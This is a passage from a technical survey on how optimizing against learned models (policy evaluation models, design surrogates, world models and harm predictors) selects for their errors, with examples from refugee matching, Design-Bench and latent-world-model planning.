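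Bastani and colleagues admit that such a sudden drop may be unlikely in practice. They needed it because their example has only one variable. They argue that with many personal characteristics and many possible actions, a model can fit badly in far more places without much effect on its overall accuracy.

### A penalty that creates a false difference

In the second example, the model can represent the truth exactly. An agency sends refugees to town A or town B. Each refugee has a characteristic x, which is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. In both towns, the outcome is b × x plus noise, where b is positive, so the choice of town makes no difference on average. Nearly all past refugees went to B.

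The analyst's model includes a coefficient for x that applies in both towns and another that applies only in B. The correct values are b and 0. But the model's predictions for people in B depend only on the sum of the two coefficients, and too few people went to A to determine them separately.

To avoid fitting noise, the analyst uses *ridge regression*, which penalizes the sum of the squared coefficients. This is a form of *regularization*, a class of methods that keep a model simple or stable but add some bias. Coefficients of b and 0 have a penalty proportional to b². Two coefficients of b/2 fit the people in B equally well with half the penalty, so the fitted coefficients are each close to b/2.

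The predictions for B are then correct, but the predictions for A are bx/2 when they should be bx. As a result, the half of the refugees with a negative x are predicted to do better in A. The new policy sends them there for a predicted average gain of about 0.2b, but the true gain is zero.

Bastani and colleagues prove that the mean squared error can shrink to zero as the dataset grows while the false gain remains. Their construction requires that the share of past refugees in A also shrink and that the penalty stay much larger than that share. If the share stayed fixed and the penalty faded, enough data would eventually correct the coefficients.

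### Why a second model can repeat the mistake

Sample splitting removes errors that vary between samples. In the example of three worthless candidates, an independent estimate of the chosen one would average zero. But an error caused by the form of the model or by its penalty recurs in every sample. A second straight line would have the same slope as the first, and a second ridge regression would divide b in the same way, so the evaluation model would repeat the false gain.

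Fresh outcomes for the chosen actions don't have this problem, at least the first time an analyst uses them. Reusing the same held-out outcomes creates other problems.

To find out how common model-based evaluation is, Bastani and colleagues searched a decade of papers in the journal *Management Science*. They used a language model to narrow 875 search results to 111, then read those and kept 55 that estimated a model from data, used it to optimize a decision and reported an improvement. Of these, 53 relied on model-based evaluation, and 35 of the 53 used exactly the same model to choose the policy and to evaluate it. The most common defence was accuracy, cited in 25 papers, while 19 cited stability and seven cited calibration. Four trained a separate evaluation model on held-out data. These papers were exposed to the bias, but the survey didn't measure how much of their reported gains was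 false.

### Checking a policy against recorded outcomes

*Inverse probability weighting* estimates the value of a new policy without predicting missing outcomes. The analyst keeps only the people who received the action that the new policy would choose for them, and weights each person's outcome by one divided by the probability of that action under the old policy. If the old policy randomly sent a quarter of refugees to a town, each of those refugees whom the new policy would also send there counts four times, to make up for similar people who went elsewhere.

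The method gives an unbiased estimate if the old probabilities are known and above zero for every action the new policy chooses, no unrecorded factor influenced both the past decisions and the outcomes, and the analyst evaluates the policy on data not used to choose it.

Reweighting data from an old policy to evaluate a new one has the drawback of high variance. If the new policy picks one action per person, the weight is the likelihood ratio between the two policies, so the policies that can multiply rare errors most are also the hardest to check. Suppose the old policy assigned 1,000 refugees to 43 towns, with every town equally likely. Only about 23 refugees would have gone to the town the new policy picks for them. If about 34% of refugees find work, an estimate from 23 people has a standard error of about 10 percentage points, so a 95% confidence interval would extend almost 20 points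 in either direction.

*Augmented inverse probability weighting* can reduce this variance. It starts with the predicted outcomes of the new policy and adds the weighted average of actual minus predicted outcomes among the matched people. This weighted average estimates how far off the predictions are, on average, under the new policy. If the old probabilities are known and the predictor comes from separate data, a poor predictor makes the estimate noisier but does not bias it.

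### The dispute over refugee matching

In 2018, Kirk Bansak and coauthors proposed assigning refugees to places where a machine-learning model predicted they would find work. That paper and a later one by another team used model-based evaluation and reported employment gains of 22% to 75%. Bastani and colleagues tested the method on simulated refugees for whom no such gain was possible.

In Bastani and colleagues' simulation, half of a refugee's chance of employment depended on personal characteristics and half on the place. No place suited one kind of refugee better than another, and every place was filled to capacity, so reassigning people could not change the expected employment rate. The researchers trained predictors on 33,000 simulated refugees, used them to assign 1,000 more among 43 places, and repeated this 250 times.

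Model-based evaluation estimated gains of around 60% with gradient-boosted trees, the type of model used in the 2018 study. It gave smaller false gains with two other types of model. Retraining the evaluation models on resampled training data removed most of the false gain for one type, reduced it for boosted trees, and did not reduce it for the third. Bastani and colleagues warn against treating any of the three as safe, because the biases changed when they altered the simulation. Inverse probability weighting was correct on average, but its estimates varied too much to be useful.

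The simulation does not show that the real policies were ineffective. Bastani and colleagues sent their critique to the researchers before publishing it, and Bansak, Paulson and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Refugee-Matching Gains to Off-Policy Evaluation Choices*, responded with new estimates from real records. For the original 2018 data and assignments, where 33.7% of refugees had found work, they report these gains:

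| Method | Gain in percentage points | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Model-based | 13.2 | Not given |
| Inverse probability weighting | 14.2 | −0.4 to 28.8 |
| Augmented weighting | 9.6 | −4.5 to 23.6 |
| Augmented weighting, using observed match rates | 10.8 | 1.1 to 20.6 |

They repeated the analysis with newer data, different models and other ways of assigning people and estimating the old probabilities. The 30 estimates that used weighting ranged from 1.6 to 20.7 points, but six of their confidence intervals extended below zero.

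Bansak and colleagues conclude that the winner's curse did not produce the original results. They suggest that regularization may have protected those results by pulling predictions towards the average and so understating real differences between places. In the ridge regression example, regularization instead created a difference between towns that did not exist, so it can bias an estimate in either direction.

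The new estimates are good evidence that matching helps, but the size of the gain is still uncertain. In the original data, augmented weighting gives a gain about a quarter smaller than the model-based estimate, and the confidence interval is far too wide to show whether that difference is real. Halving the interval's width would require data on about four times as many refugees.

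## What happens when the options are new designs far from the data?

An agent that creates new designs can choose one unlike anything in its data, and its predictions for such a design may be badly wrong. Simple search methods sometimes return designs much worse than the best one already known. Several methods reduce the problem by lowering the predicted scores of unfamiliar designs or keeping the search near the data, but none makes it safe to skip measuring the chosen design.

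### Designing from old measurements

*Offline model-based optimization* means searching for a better design using only past measurements. An engineer takes a fixed set of designs with measured scores and fits a *surrogate*, a model that predicts the true score, which is expensive to measure. The engineer then searches for the design with the highest predicted score.

A biologist might have brightness measurements for 5,000 versions of a fluorescent protein and want a brighter one. A chemist might want a molecule with a stronger biological effect, and a roboticist might want leg sizes and positions that make a robot run faster. Measuring each new design would require making the protein, synthesizing the molecule or building the robot.

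In their review *Offline Model-Based Optimization*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) contrast this with online optimization, where the engineer measures some of the proposed designs and updates the surrogate. Testing an overestimated design online wastes a measurement but also corrects the surrogate, so uncertain designs are worth trying. Offline, nothing corrects the error, so most methods avoid uncertain designs.

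A search over all possible designs can return one that the process that generated the data would never have produced, so the likelihood-ratio bound for best-of-N does not apply.

### How gradient ascent leaves the data

The simplest search method is *gradient ascent*. It starts from a good measured design and calculates the surrogate's gradient, which is the direction of change that raises the predicted score fastest. It moves the design a small step in that direction, then repeats:

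new design = old design + step size × gradient of the surrogate at the old design

Suppose a robot's design consists of the lengths of its left and right legs, a and b. Its true score is the average of a and b, minus (a − b)². Every robot in the data has equal legs, so its score equals its leg length. A surrogate that computes 2a − b predicts all these scores exactly, and would also pass a test on held-out robots with equal legs. Its gradient is 2 for the left leg and −1 for the right. Starting with both legs at 1 and a step size of 0.1, ascent gives:

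| Step | Left leg | Right leg | Predicted score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 1.2 | 0.9 | 1.5 | 0.96 |
| 2 | 1.4 | 0.8 | 2.0 | 0.74 |
| 5 | 2.0 | 0.5 | 3.5 | −1.00 |

No robot in the data has unequal legs, so a surrogate that computes the average of a and b would fit equally well, and the data cannot show which surrogate is right. Ascent on this surrogate would lengthen both legs together.

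Real designs have dozens or thousands of variables, and the measured designs usually occupy a small part of the space. The surrogate's slope in directions the data don't cover depends on arbitrary details of training, and gradient ascent follows the steepest slopes. *Design-Bench* (Trabucco, Geng and colleagues, 2022) compares the results to adversarial examples, which are inputs deliberately altered to make a model give a wrong answer.

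Training several surrogates and checking whether they agree does not reliably reveal the problem. Fu and Levine (2021), in *Offline Model-Based Optimization via Normalized Maximum Likelihood Estimation*, trained 32 networks on resampled data from a simple curve. Far from the data, the networks tended to give similar predictions even where they were wrong. Fu and Levine instead estimate, for each possible score, how well a model could fit the data if the new design had that score. Far from the data, a network can fit almost any score, so the method reports high uncertainty there.

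### What plain ascent achieves on Design-Bench

Design-Bench is a set of eight tasks for comparing offline methods. It hides the best measured designs, such as the top 40% of the robot shapes, to leave room for improvement. Each method proposes 128 designs, which the benchmark then scores by lookup, simulation or a separate model trained on more data. On the benchmark's scale, 0 is the worst design in the full dataset and 1 is the best, including the hidden ones. Trabucco and colleagues report these averages for plain gradient ascent:

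| Task | Design | Best in the visible data | Ascent, best of 128 | Ascent, median of 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TF Bind 8 | 8-letter DNA sequence | 0.44 | 0.98 | 0.61 |
| TF Bind 10 | 10-letter DNA sequence | 0.47 | 0.66 | 0.47 |
| Superconductor | Chemical formula | 0.40 | 0.52 | 0.48 |
| Hopper | Robot controller | 1.00 | 1.04 | Not given |
| D'Kitty | Shape of a four-legged robot | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.51 |
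| NAS | Neural network architecture | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| ChEMBL | Molecule | 0.61 | 0.31 | −1.77 |
| Ant | Shape of a four-legged robot | 0.57 | 0.29 | 0.13 |

Ascent did very well on TF Bind 8, probably because the visible data contain half of all possible 8-letter sequences, so the search cannot go far from them. In Ant, each design has 60 continuous variables, and small changes to a robot's shape can ruin its performance. Even the best of 128 proposals for Ant scored about half as high as the best visible design.

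Reporting the best of 128 designs also hides much of the risk for an agent that has to act on its first choice, because the best is chosen using true scores, which the agent doesn't have when it acts. In *Generative Adversarial Model-Based Optimization via Source Critic Regularization*, Yao, Gardner and colleagues (2024) separately tested the single design that each method ranked first. On TF Bind 8, plain ascent's top-ranked design averaged 0.43, slightly below the best visible design, while its best of 128 averaged 0.98.

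These results depend heavily on the setup. On an earlier version of the Ant task, Fu and Levine found that plain ascent beat every other method they tried. It averaged 400, compared with 109 for the best design in the data.

### Why staying near the data limits improvement

An engineer could avoid unfamiliar designs by keeping the search very close to the measured ones, but a design that beats all the measured ones usually has to differ from them somewhat. Trabucco and colleagues note that in almost all practical problems the best designs lie in the tail of the data, where examples are scarce.

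Moving away from the data is safer when the parts of a design contribute separately to its score. Suppose a design has two variables, x and y, and its true score is −x² − y². One measured design may have nearly the right x and another nearly the right y. If the surrogate has learned that the variables contribute separately, the search can combine these values into a design better than any in the data. Proteins may allow similar combinations, since their brightness depends partly on separate groups of neighbouring amino acids. If the parts interact in ways that the data don't show, combining them like this gives bad designs.

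### Lowering the scores of designs that ascent finds

*Conservative objective models*, a form of pessimism, try to remove overestimates during training. The method comes from Trabucco, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *Conservative Objective Models for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization*. At each training step, the algorithm takes designs from the data and runs 50 steps of gradient ascent on the current surrogate. It then adjusts the surrogate to reduce this loss:

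mean squared error on the data + α × (average score of the designs found by ascent − average score of the designs in the data)

The second term lowers the scores of designs found by ascent and raises those of measured designs. The final search also takes 50 steps to keep it in the region where training has lowered the scores.

In the two-legged example, a surrogate that computes 2a − b and one that computes the average of a and b both fit the data exactly. One ascent step raises the predicted score by 0.5 with the first but by only 0.05 with the second, so the penalty favours the average, which is the better guide.

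Trabucco and colleagues prove that if α is large enough, the designs found by ascent have an average predicted score no higher than their average true score. The proof assumes limits on how steeply the true function and the surrogate can change, and uses a simplified model of how neural networks train. The result covers only the average, so the surrogate can still overestimate individual designs. The engineer can't check whether α is large enough without new measurements. If α is too large, the search can't move away from the data. The algorithm therefore adjusts α during training to keep the gap between the two average scores below a fixed limit.

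In the later benchmark paper by Trabucco and colleagues, this method's best design out of 128 scored 0.94 on Ant, compared with 0.29 for plain ascent. Its median score was 0.52, so a typical proposal was slightly worse than the best visible design. On Superconductor, its best design scored 0.44, below plain ascent's 0.52.

It can also fail badly. Yao and colleagues tried it on a simple function of two variables, where the best design in the data scored −13. Its first choice averaged −3,099, far worse than plain ascent's −245.

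### Keeping the search near the data with a critic

A *source critic* is a second network trained to distinguish measured designs from proposed ones by giving the measured ones higher scores. Yao and colleagues use it to constrain the search: a proposed design should score at least the average for measured designs. A critic trained on robots with equal legs would tend to give low scores to robots with very unequal legs.

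The algorithm turns this constraint into a penalty. It maximizes the surrogate's score minus λ times the amount by which the design's critic score falls short. With λ at zero, the critic has no effect on the search, while a very large λ leads to designs that resemble the data. During the search, the algorithm recalculates λ and regularly retrains the critic on the latest proposals. In Yao and colleagues' tests, no fixed λ was best on all eight tasks.

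One of these tasks was to design a molecule that repels water, is easy to make and has few rings of atoms. The best molecule in the data scored 11.3. Yao and colleagues used *Bayesian optimization*, a search method that chooses what to try next using a model of the uncertainty about untried designs. Its first choice scored −52.5 on average without the critic and 21.3 with it. The scores varied widely between runs in both cases.

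The failures probably came from the surrogate's large errors on rare molecules. Only 2.7% of the molecules in the data had two or more rings, and the surrogate's root mean squared error was 25.5 on these, compared with 4.6 on all molecules. The example that Yao and colleagues show from the unconstrained search had two rings.

The critic did not help every search method. With gradient ascent on the same task, adding it lowered the average from −5.4 to −68.6. When Yao and colleagues could measure 128 proposals and keep the best, Bayesian optimization averaged 135 without the critic and 122 with it. Measuring the proposals had removed the bad designs, so the constraint was no longer much use.

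### Learning the order of designs

A surrogate can predict the wrong scores and still rank designs correctly. In *Offline Model-Based Optimization by Learning to Rank* (2024), Tan, Xue and colleagues therefore train surrogates to rank designs instead of predicting their scores. They draw random lists of 1,000 measured designs and train the surrogate to give the most weight to those with the highest true scores.

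To test whether surrogates with smaller errors lead to better final designs, researchers trained five types of surrogate and measured their errors on Design-Bench's held-out designs. The rank correlation between accuracy and final design quality was at most 0.24 on five tasks, and negative on three of them. A measure of how well each surrogate picked out the top designs had a higher correlation with final design quality on every task, from −0.09 to 0.52, but was still a weak guide on most of them.

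Tan and colleagues' best ranking method had an average rank of 2.2 among 22 methods, compared with 11.6 for plain ascent. But when they changed only the training loss in plain ascent, its scores rose by 2% to 4%. On Ant, its score went from 0.27 to 0.28, while the full ranking method reached 0.95. Most of the full method's advantage must have come from other differences, such as the random lists or the search settings.

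Training a surrogate to rank designs instead of predicting their values does not make up for missing data. The surrogate 2a − b already ranks every equal-legged robot correctly, so training it on the order of those robots would not correct it. Ranking scores also have no natural units, so an agent cannot compare them with a price or a safety limit.

### Where the methods stand

Kim and colleagues divide the field into work on better surrogates, such as the methods above, and work on generative models, which learn to produce designs resembling the data and can be steered toward high scores. Many methods combine the two. The review lists realistic benchmarks and better estimates of surrogates' uncertainty among the open problems.

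The existing comparisons don't settle which method is best. Conservative models, the source critic and the ranking method each came first overall in the paper that introduced them. Conservative models came second in Yao and colleagues' comparison, but in Tan and colleagues' they had an average rank of 9.5, not far ahead of plain ascent. Tan and colleagues also left out three of Design-Bench's eight tasks: Hopper because of a bug, ChEMBL because almost all methods gave the same result, and NAS because evaluating it took too much computation.

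### When can a surrogate replace an experiment?

In *When May a Model Replace the Experiment?*, Ma and Zhao (2026) describe an automated laboratory that reported making dozens of new compounds, guided by a surrogate model's rankings of crystals. Independent researchers later concluded that most of the compounds were misidentified or already known. Ma and Zhao propose letting a surrogate suggest any design, but using only real measurements to support conclusions about how good the design is. A bad surrogate can then waste measurements without invalidating the conclusion.

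They also propose an audit of how far to trust a surrogate's choices. The auditor draws a pool of candidates, lets the surrogate pick one, measures only that pick, and repeats with new pools. After about 300 rounds without a serious overestimate, the auditor can conclude with 95% confidence that at most 1% of picks are seriously overestimated. With pools of 1,000 candidates, getting the same assurance by testing candidates at random could take about 300,000 measurements, as calculated earlier.

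Testing on random candidates can also fail to distinguish a safe surrogate from a dangerous one. Ma and Zhao trained two surrogates in the same way, and each seriously overestimated about 25% of random candidates. When they were used to pick from 1,000 candidates, the pick was never seriously overestimated with one surrogate and always was with the other. An audit therefore applies only to the trained surrogate and source of candidates it covered, and the auditor must repeat it if either changes.

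The number of measurements an audit needs depends on what the auditor wants to establish. Ma and Zhao used 120 measurements to set a minimum value that a surrogate's pick from 100 neural network designs should fall below at most 20% of the time. In 12 such audits, between 3% and 10% of later picks fell below it. When they instead set the minimum using 120 random candidates, with the same 20% target, up to 99% of picks fell below it. The method using random candidates was a simple conformal one, and more elaborate conformal methods can account for selection, including in protein design. Showing that a pick is close to the best in its pool takes many more measurements, at least 5,990 for pools of 100 and a failure rate of 10%.

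Audited surrogates can still save many measurements. Random search takes about 100 measurements to find a neural network design in the top 1%. Search with an audited surrogate took about four, because roughly one pick in four was in the top 1%. That is a 25-fold saving. For a project that needs 100 such designs, the saving is 14-fold after including the 200 measurements for training and 120 for the audit. A better search method without a surrogate might narrow the gap.

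In a task of choosing settings for a machine-learning model, Ma and Zhao trained a surrogate on only the worse half of the options. When they skipped the measurements, the surrogate overestimated the value of its pick, predicting 0.43 when the true value was 0.34.

All these experiments used machine-learning tasks or invented problems with known answers, and they used surrogates to pick from existing candidates. Ma and Zhao did not test the audit on gradient ascent or laboratory work. For a new protein or material, even the 120-measurement audit would require making and testing 120 designs.

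## What happens when a planner searches a learned model of the world?

An agent that searches a learned model of the world for the best plan can find one that works in the model but fails in reality. Searching longer sometimes makes this worse, because each round of the search also selects for the model's errors. The damage varies widely between tasks. Replanning as the agent acts repairs much of it. Checking whether a plan agrees with its own predicted outcome can also repair much of it. Training the model on the trajectories that planners produce has had mixed results.

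### How a planner uses a world model

A *world model* is a learned function that predicts how an agent's surroundings will change if it takes a given action. A planner can feed each prediction back into the model to predict the outcome of a sequence of actions before the agent takes any of them.

Many recent world models are *latent*. An encoder turns each camera image into a list of numbers, and the model predicts the next list instead of the next image. The user supplies an image of the goal. The planner scores each action sequence by the squared distance between the predicted final list and the goal image's list, where lower is better.

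A common way to search for a low cost is the *cross-entropy method*. With DINO-WM, a widely used latent world model, it works as follows:

1. Sample 300 action sequences from a normal distribution.
2. Use the world model to predict the outcome and cost of each one.
3. Keep the 30 sequences with the lowest predicted cost.
4. Set the distribution's mean and spread to match those 30.
5. Repeat for 30 rounds, then return the final mean as the plan.

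### Why the search favours underestimated costs

A sequence can survive a round because it is good or because the model underestimates its cost. In the early rounds the candidates differ greatly, so most survivors are better. Suppose their true costs have a standard deviation of 4 and the model's errors have a standard deviation of 1. By the formula for regressional Goodhart, 94% of a difference in predicted cost reflects a difference in true cost. As the search narrows, the candidates become more alike. If the standard deviation of their true costs falls to 1 while the errors stay the same size, that share falls to 50%.

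The errors can also build on each other. Best-of-N draws every candidate from a fixed distribution, but the cross-entropy method samples each round around the previous round's survivors. If those plans survived because their predicted scores were too high, the next round samples near them and favors plans with even larger errors. The first round might almost never have produced the final plan.

In *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, Tian, Wen and Li (2026) compared the predicted and true costs of plans on Wall, a simulated task in which an agent must pass through a door to reach a goal in the next room. They executed 50 candidate plans from a single round of the search. On average, 85% of a difference in predicted cost carried over to the true cost at round 10, but only 44% did at round 20.

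Boney, Di Palo and colleagues described the problem early, in *Regularizing Trajectory Optimization with Denoising Autoencoders* (2019): "Planning is effectively an adversarial attack against the agent's own forward model." They trained a model on about half a million steps from a simulated chemical reactor, then searched for valve settings that would raise production quickly. The resulting plan broke the reactor's pressure limit, and its outcome was far from the prediction.

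They addressed this by penalizing unfamiliar trajectories. They trained a second network to remove noise from recorded trajectories, then ran each plan through it. The more the network changed a plan, the larger the penalty. With the penalty, the reactor reached its target in about ten hours. The penalty also improved planning for a simulated running robot, but learning stalled after about ten episodes, perhaps because the penalty discouraged the agent from trying anything new.

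### When longer searches give worse plans

Tian and colleagues ran the cross-entropy method on 148 Wall problems and executed its current plan after every round. The success rate peaked at 0.56 after 11 rounds, then fell to 0.39 after 30 and 0.28 after 60, while the predicted cost kept falling.

The decline was much smaller on two other tasks, which used a world model called LeWM. Success fell from a peak of 0.68 to 0.64 on Cube, where a robot arm moves a cube, and from a peak of 0.80 to 0.77 on TwoRoom, another navigation task. Each peak is the best of 30 noisy success rates, so it is slightly inflated by the optimizer's curse. When Tian and colleagues chose the stopping round on separate problems, stopping early still gave 0.56 on Wall and 0.68 on Cube. On TwoRoom it gave 0.77, no better than the full search.

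Tian and colleagues define a planner's *adversarial rate* as the share of problems on which its final plan fails, counting only problems that its plan solved after at least one round of search. On Wall, the search found a working plan for 122 problems but ended with a failing plan for 64 of them, a rate of 52%. Of thirteen combinations of world model, task and planner, seven had rates between 14% and 68%, and the other six had rates of at most 8%.

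The adversarial rate can overstate the harm from longer searches. A planner whose plans randomly switched between success and failure would have a positive rate even if longer searches did no harm on average. On Cube, the search found a working plan for 76% of problems at some point, but no single round solved more than 68%, so different problems were solved in different rounds.

Much of the effect on Wall also came from faulty data. In the recorded images, the agent moves two units for each unit of action, but in the stored positions it moves only one. The trained model predicted that actions would move the agent half as far as they did, so the search chose actions that were too large. The model's error on held-out data looked normal. After Tian and colleagues retrained it on corrected positions, the success rate rose to 0.82 and the adversarial rate fell to 5%. Four of the seven combinations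 with high adversarial rates were on Wall, but the other three were on Cube and Reacher, a task with a jointed arm.

Chen (2026), in *When More Planning Hurts*, ran a small test of a different planner on Push-T, where an agent pushes a T-shaped block to a target. Chen varied the number of plan updates at one decision and kept it fixed at later decisions. With 4, 8 and 12 updates, the agent solved 9, 8 and 7 of 16 cases. In the two cases where the outcome changed, the failing plan had a lower predicted cost than the successful one. But both cases came from the same scene, so the test is weak evidence of how common this is.

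### Why bad plans are hard to spot

Some of the bad plans on Wall used actions larger than any in the training data. Clipping actions to the range of that data lowered the adversarial rate on Wall from 52% to 37%. On Cube the rate stayed at 16%, because most bad plans there combined ordinary actions into a sequence that the model mispredicted. On TwoRoom, clipping lowered the rate from 7% to 1% but also lowered success from 0.77 to 0.70.

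Another idea, rejecting plans whose predicted outcomes look unfamiliar, can miss bad plans because the planner has already selected for predictions that resemble the goal, which is usually an ordinary scene. On Wall, all but one of the bad plans had a predicted outcome as close to the training data as a real image would be.

Tian and colleagues tested several such *novelty scores* on problems that the search had already solved once. They measured how often a failing plan scored as more suspicious than a successful one, where guessing would give 0.50. Distance to the nearest training example gave 0.47 on Wall and 0.46 on Cube, and the best of the other novelty scores gave 0.56 and 0.63. Scores based on the size of the planned actions reached at most 0.63.

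The risk also depends on which plan the planner returns. *Measuring the Planner in Latent World Model Evaluation* (Yin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) compared two planners on 24 Push-T problems, with each action held for five steps. The cross-entropy method, which returns an average of good candidates, solved 21. Its plans had a median predicted cost of 0.075 and a median true cost of 0.081. The other planner returned the single candidate with the lowest predicted cost and solved only 6. Its median predicted cost was 0.132, but the true cost was 0.535, and 35% of its five-step moves were outside the range of the training data.

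### Checking a plan against its own prediction

A plan contains both actions and the states that the model predicts will follow. Tian and colleagues' *round-trip check* tests whether they match. A small second network, trained on real data, takes two consecutive predicted states and estimates which action would lead from the first to the second. The planner then penalizes any difference between the estimated and planned actions.

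On Wall, suppose a plan's actions add up to 4. In the real images they would move the agent 8 units, but the model predicts a move of 4. The second network has learned that a move of 4 takes actions adding up to 2, so the mismatch between 2 and 4 raises the plan's cost.

The check compares sums because these world models predict only one state for every five actions. An agent that moves two units on the first action and then waits ends up in the same place as one that waits and then moves two units. On TwoRoom, a network could recover the sum of five actions almost perfectly from the states, but it predicted the individual actions no better than guessing their average.

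In each round, the planner ranks candidates by:

predicted cost + β × (spread of predicted costs / spread of mismatches) × mismatch

The ratio puts the two terms on the same scale, and β sets the weight given to the mismatch. The check added 0.2% to planning time on Wall and 3.1% on Cube. The table gives the success rate of a single plan, with and without the check. MPPI is another planner that samples action sequences.

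| World model | Task | Planner | Adversarial rate | Success alone | Success with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO-WM | Wall | MPPI | 68% | 0.24 | 0.55 |
| DINO-WM | Wall | Cross-entropy | 52% | 0.39 | 0.76 |
| LeWM | Reacher | Cross-entropy | 47% | 0.37 | 0.41 |
| JEPA-WM | Wall | MPPI | 32% | 0.56 | 0.94 |
| LeWM | Cube | MPPI | 17% | 0.62 | 0.72 |
| LeWM | Cube | Cross-entropy | 16% | 0.64 | 0.79 |
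| JEPA-WM | Wall | Cross-entropy | 14% | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| LeWM | Push-T | Cross-entropy | 8% | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| LeWM | TwoRoom | Cross-entropy | 7% | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| LeWM | TwoRoom | MPPI | 7% | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| JEPA-WM | Push-T | Cross-entropy | 6% | 0.67 | 0.52 |
| DINO-WM | Push-T | Cross-entropy | 0% | 0.92 | 0.88 |
| DINO-WM | PointMaze | Cross-entropy | 0% | 1.00 | 0.92 |

The check helped all seven planners with high adversarial rates, five of them by a statistically clear margin. It lowered success for five of the six planners with lower rates, so measuring the rate before using the check is worthwhile. The gain on Reacher was small, probably because the effects of joint torques aren't simply additive.

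On Wall, the check led to a higher success rate than stopping the search at its best round (0.56) or penalizing plans on which five world models disagreed (0.61). But a planner can also search against the check. Doubling the search to 60 rounds lowered success with the check from 0.76 to 0.65.

### How far replanning helps

Agents often carry out part or all of a plan, observe the result and plan again. A bad plan then matters less, because the next one starts from what actually happened. In Tian and colleagues' experiments without the check, replanning raised the success rate from 0.64 to 0.70 on Cube and from 0.77 to 0.85 on TwoRoom. On Wall, the agent reached 0.88 with its second plan. But the standard Wall procedure with replanning stops each search after 10 rounds, before the decline begins, so this result doesn't show whether replanning could offset the decline in a longer search.

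Zhang and Li (2026), in *Do Latent World Models Really Select the Right Actions?*, varied both replanning and the amount of search. Their small search scored 320 action sequences per plan, and their large one scored 9,000. With JEPA-WM, the success rates were:

| Task | Small search, one plan | Small search, replanning | Large search, one plan | Large search, replanning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointMaze | 61.8% | 89.6% | 77.1% | 91.0% |
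| Push-T | 12.5% | 36.1% | 67.4% | 68.1% |
| Wall | 27.1% | 54.9% | 73.6% | 87.5% |

Here the larger search did better every time, even on Wall. This is compatible with Tian and colleagues' results, because comparing two search sizes can't show whether performance peaks between them. A very small search may fail because it never finds a good plan.

Zhang and Li also executed all the candidates from the final round of each search. After the large search, the candidate with the lowest predicted cost succeeded about as often as a random one, so predicted cost was little help in choosing among them.

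Replanning barely helped on Push-T after a large search, possibly because new observations correct the predicted state but not how the planner measures distance to the goal. Zhang and Li tested this measure by applying it to the candidates' real outcomes instead of their predicted ones. This removed about 90% of the loss from choosing the wrong candidate on PointMaze but less than 10% on Push-T, so better predictions alone would not have helped much on Push-T.

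Yin and colleagues also found that replanning repaired most failures in navigation but few on Push-T. Of 600 navigation episodes, 179 had failed after the first plan and 33 after the third. They showed that many failures come from poor searching. With the same models and amount of search, they changed how the planner sampled actions and cut failures across three world models from 135 to 61.

Replanning can even make the problem worse. Boney and colleagues point out that a planner often starts each search from its previous solution, so it keeps exploiting the same model errors. Replanning also can't undo an action that has already broken something or hurt someone.

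### Training on the trajectories that planners produce

If a planner finds errors in a world model, an obvious response is to retrain the model on what the planned actions really do. Parthasarathy, Kalra and colleagues (2025) tried this with DINO-WM in *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning*. They planned by following the model's gradient towards lower predicted cost, ran the resulting actions in a simulator, and trained the model on the outcomes.

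With replanning, this raised success on PointMaze from 68% to 88% but did not change it on Push-T (76%) or Wall (80%). With single plans, success fell from 54% to 52% on Push-T and from 24% to 14% on PointMaze, and rose from 10% to 18% on Wall. Each task had 50 problems, so the smaller changes could be due to chance.

The training made the model more accurate on Push-T plans, and its errors were no longer larger on planned trajectories than on recorded expert ones. But the agent solved no more problems than before. New data also correct only the errors that the old planner found, and a planner may find different ones in the retrained model. *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) therefore describes a loop that collects the planner's failures, retrains the model and the planner, and repeats.

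Parthasarathy and colleagues had more success with a method that needs no new trajectories. They slightly altered the recorded states and actions in whatever direction most increased the model's error, then trained the model to predict the original outcome. This smooths the predicted cost, so small changes to a plan are less likely to produce a false improvement. With replanning, the success rate rose to at least 92% on all three tasks.

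In *Action-Consequence Alignment for Reliable Planning and Self-Improving in Latent World Models*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2026) instead target errors in how world models rank similar actions. They found cases where a model predicted that a slightly altered action would lead closer to the recorded outcome than the recorded action would, but in the simulator it ended up further away. Their training method searches for such alternatives and penalizes the model if, on average, it predicts that they fit the outcome better than the real actions. This raised one world model's success rate from 82% to 96% on a strict version of TwoRoom, but the gain on Push-T was only 3 percentage points.

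A planner can also avoid unfamiliar actions by searching near those of a policy that already works. *Back on Track* (2026) does this to correct a robot's actions, and reports that the planner still exploits model errors, but less.

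## What happens when the learned estimate is of harm?

An agent can use predicted harm as a limit by discarding every plan whose predicted harm is too high, then picking the most valuable plan that remains. This does not avoid the optimizer's curse. The harmful plans that remain are those whose harm the predictor underestimated, and if harmful plans tend to be more valuable, picking the most valuable plan favors them. Reinforcement learning agents show a similar bias in practice. One proposed guardrail resists this selection effect in theory, but only under assumptions that a learned predictor may not meet.

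### A filter that misses one harmful plan in a hundred

Suppose an agent considers 10,000 plans, of which 100 are harmful. A harm predictor misses each harmful plan with probability 1%, independently of the others, and never flags a harmless one. The agent discards the flagged plans and picks the most valuable of the rest.

On average, one harmful plan gets through. The probability that at least one does is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. If every harmful plan is more valuable than every harmless one, the agent picks a harmful plan about 63% of the time. If harm and value are unrelated, it does so only about 0.01% of the time, because it is also choosing among 9,900 harmless plans.

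Most real cases probably lie between these extremes. Suppose the values of both kinds of plan are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, but harmful plans are worth more on average. If 1% of plans are harmful, the chance of picking a harmful one is:

| Average advantage of harmful plans | 1,000 plans | 10,000 plans | 100,000 plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.01% |
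| 1 | 0.2% | 0.3% | 0.5% |
| 2 | 1% | 4% | 10% |
| 3 | 4% | 19% | 57% |
| Always more valuable | 10% | 63% | Nearly 100% |

The number of plans matters only if more harmful plans tend to have higher value. They often do, because precautions take time and money. A building plan that skips a safety inspection is cheaper, and a delivery robot that ignores a speed limit arrives sooner.

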